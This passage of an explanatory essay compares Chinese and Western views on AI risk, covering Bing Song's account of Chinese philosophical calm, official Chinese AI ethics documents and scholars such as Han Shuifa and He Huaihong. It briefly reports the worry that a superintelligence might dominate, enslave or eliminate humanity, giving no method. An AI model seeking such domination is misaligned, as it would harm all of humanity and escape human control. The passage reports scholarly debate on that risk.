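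An offer to talk does not set a limit that each side can verify. DigiChina's *Forum* reports that by July 2026, China and the United States were taking tit-for-tat cybersecurity measures aimed at the most advanced models. A government that suspects its rival of cheating has a reason to keep building. Specialists are not confident about the alternatives either. Fudan University's *New Book Release丨Artificial Superintelligence* (2026) announces a book by Yang Qingfeng on how to respond to superintelligence, and one of the book's recommenders warns that every strategy has shortcomings and may be ineffective.

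### Are Chinese philosophers less alarmed?

Bing Song writes in *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for the magazine *Noema*, that Chinese philosophers share several Western worries about AI, including the loss of human autonomy and of purpose in life. Confucians seem to her the most alarmed, because robots that care for the elderly threaten the family ties on which Confucian ethics depends. But she finds much less panic about human extinction in China than in the West, and she offers three explanations.

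She first points out that Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism do not place human beings above everything else in the universe. Daoist teaching is full of immortals, so a digital being could be one more kind of super-being. Chinese thought also treats change as normal. The *Book of Changes* describes a universe in constant motion, and Buddhists regard the perceived world as impermanent. Finally, all three traditions stress self-cultivation, which leads many philosophers to trace the danger to human conduct. They think people who are not ethically responsible will not create morally sound AI.

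Official Chinese documents lend some support to the first explanation. Di Toro observes that the European Union's 2019 guidelines give human beings a unique moral primacy, while a 2022 Chinese position paper calls for "people-centered" AI without mentioning primacy. In 2021, a Chinese government committee issued ethical norms that call for harmony and friendliness between humans and computers. But the norms also make humans ultimately responsible, and the position paper says governments should pay attention to worst-case scenarios.

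Song's comparison has another weakness. She reports that many Chinese philosophers do not believe that machine intelligence will exceed human intelligence. Someone who is calm because of that forecast may stop being calm if it starts to look doubtful. A person who believes that humans have no special rank in the universe could still object to human extinction. Song adds that respect for natural ways of life may require people to guide AI and sometimes to suppress it.

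Other Chinese authors describe a more worried mood. Han Shuifa (2019), in *人工智能时代的人文主义* (Humanism in the Age of Artificial Intelligence), names the risk that a superintelligence might dominate, enslave or even eliminate humanity. Han, who is in He Huaihong's department at Peking University, calls the prevailing attitude to AI helpless and pessimistic, but defends a positive outlook, arguing that people also raise their own intellectual abilities as they invent and improve AI. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* collects experts' warnings, given mostly in Chinese and often to exclusively Chinese audiences, and argues that these warnings are unlikely to be a show for foreigners.

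It is unclear whether He Huaihong belongs with the alarmed or the calm in this comparison. Song does not name him in her essay, and the announcement of the 2020 book does not place him in either group. His inclusion in the book doesn't show his view either, since Zhao calls unlimited technological progress a possible "dangerous gamble" in one chapter and Zeng Yi writes about building a harmonious society of humans and AI in another. The title of He's chapter suggests neither alarm nor calm, and titles can mislead. Li Chenyang's chapter is called "The AI Challenge and the End of Humanity", yet Big Think counts Li among the philosophers who argue that AI may have a place within the Confucian moral order.
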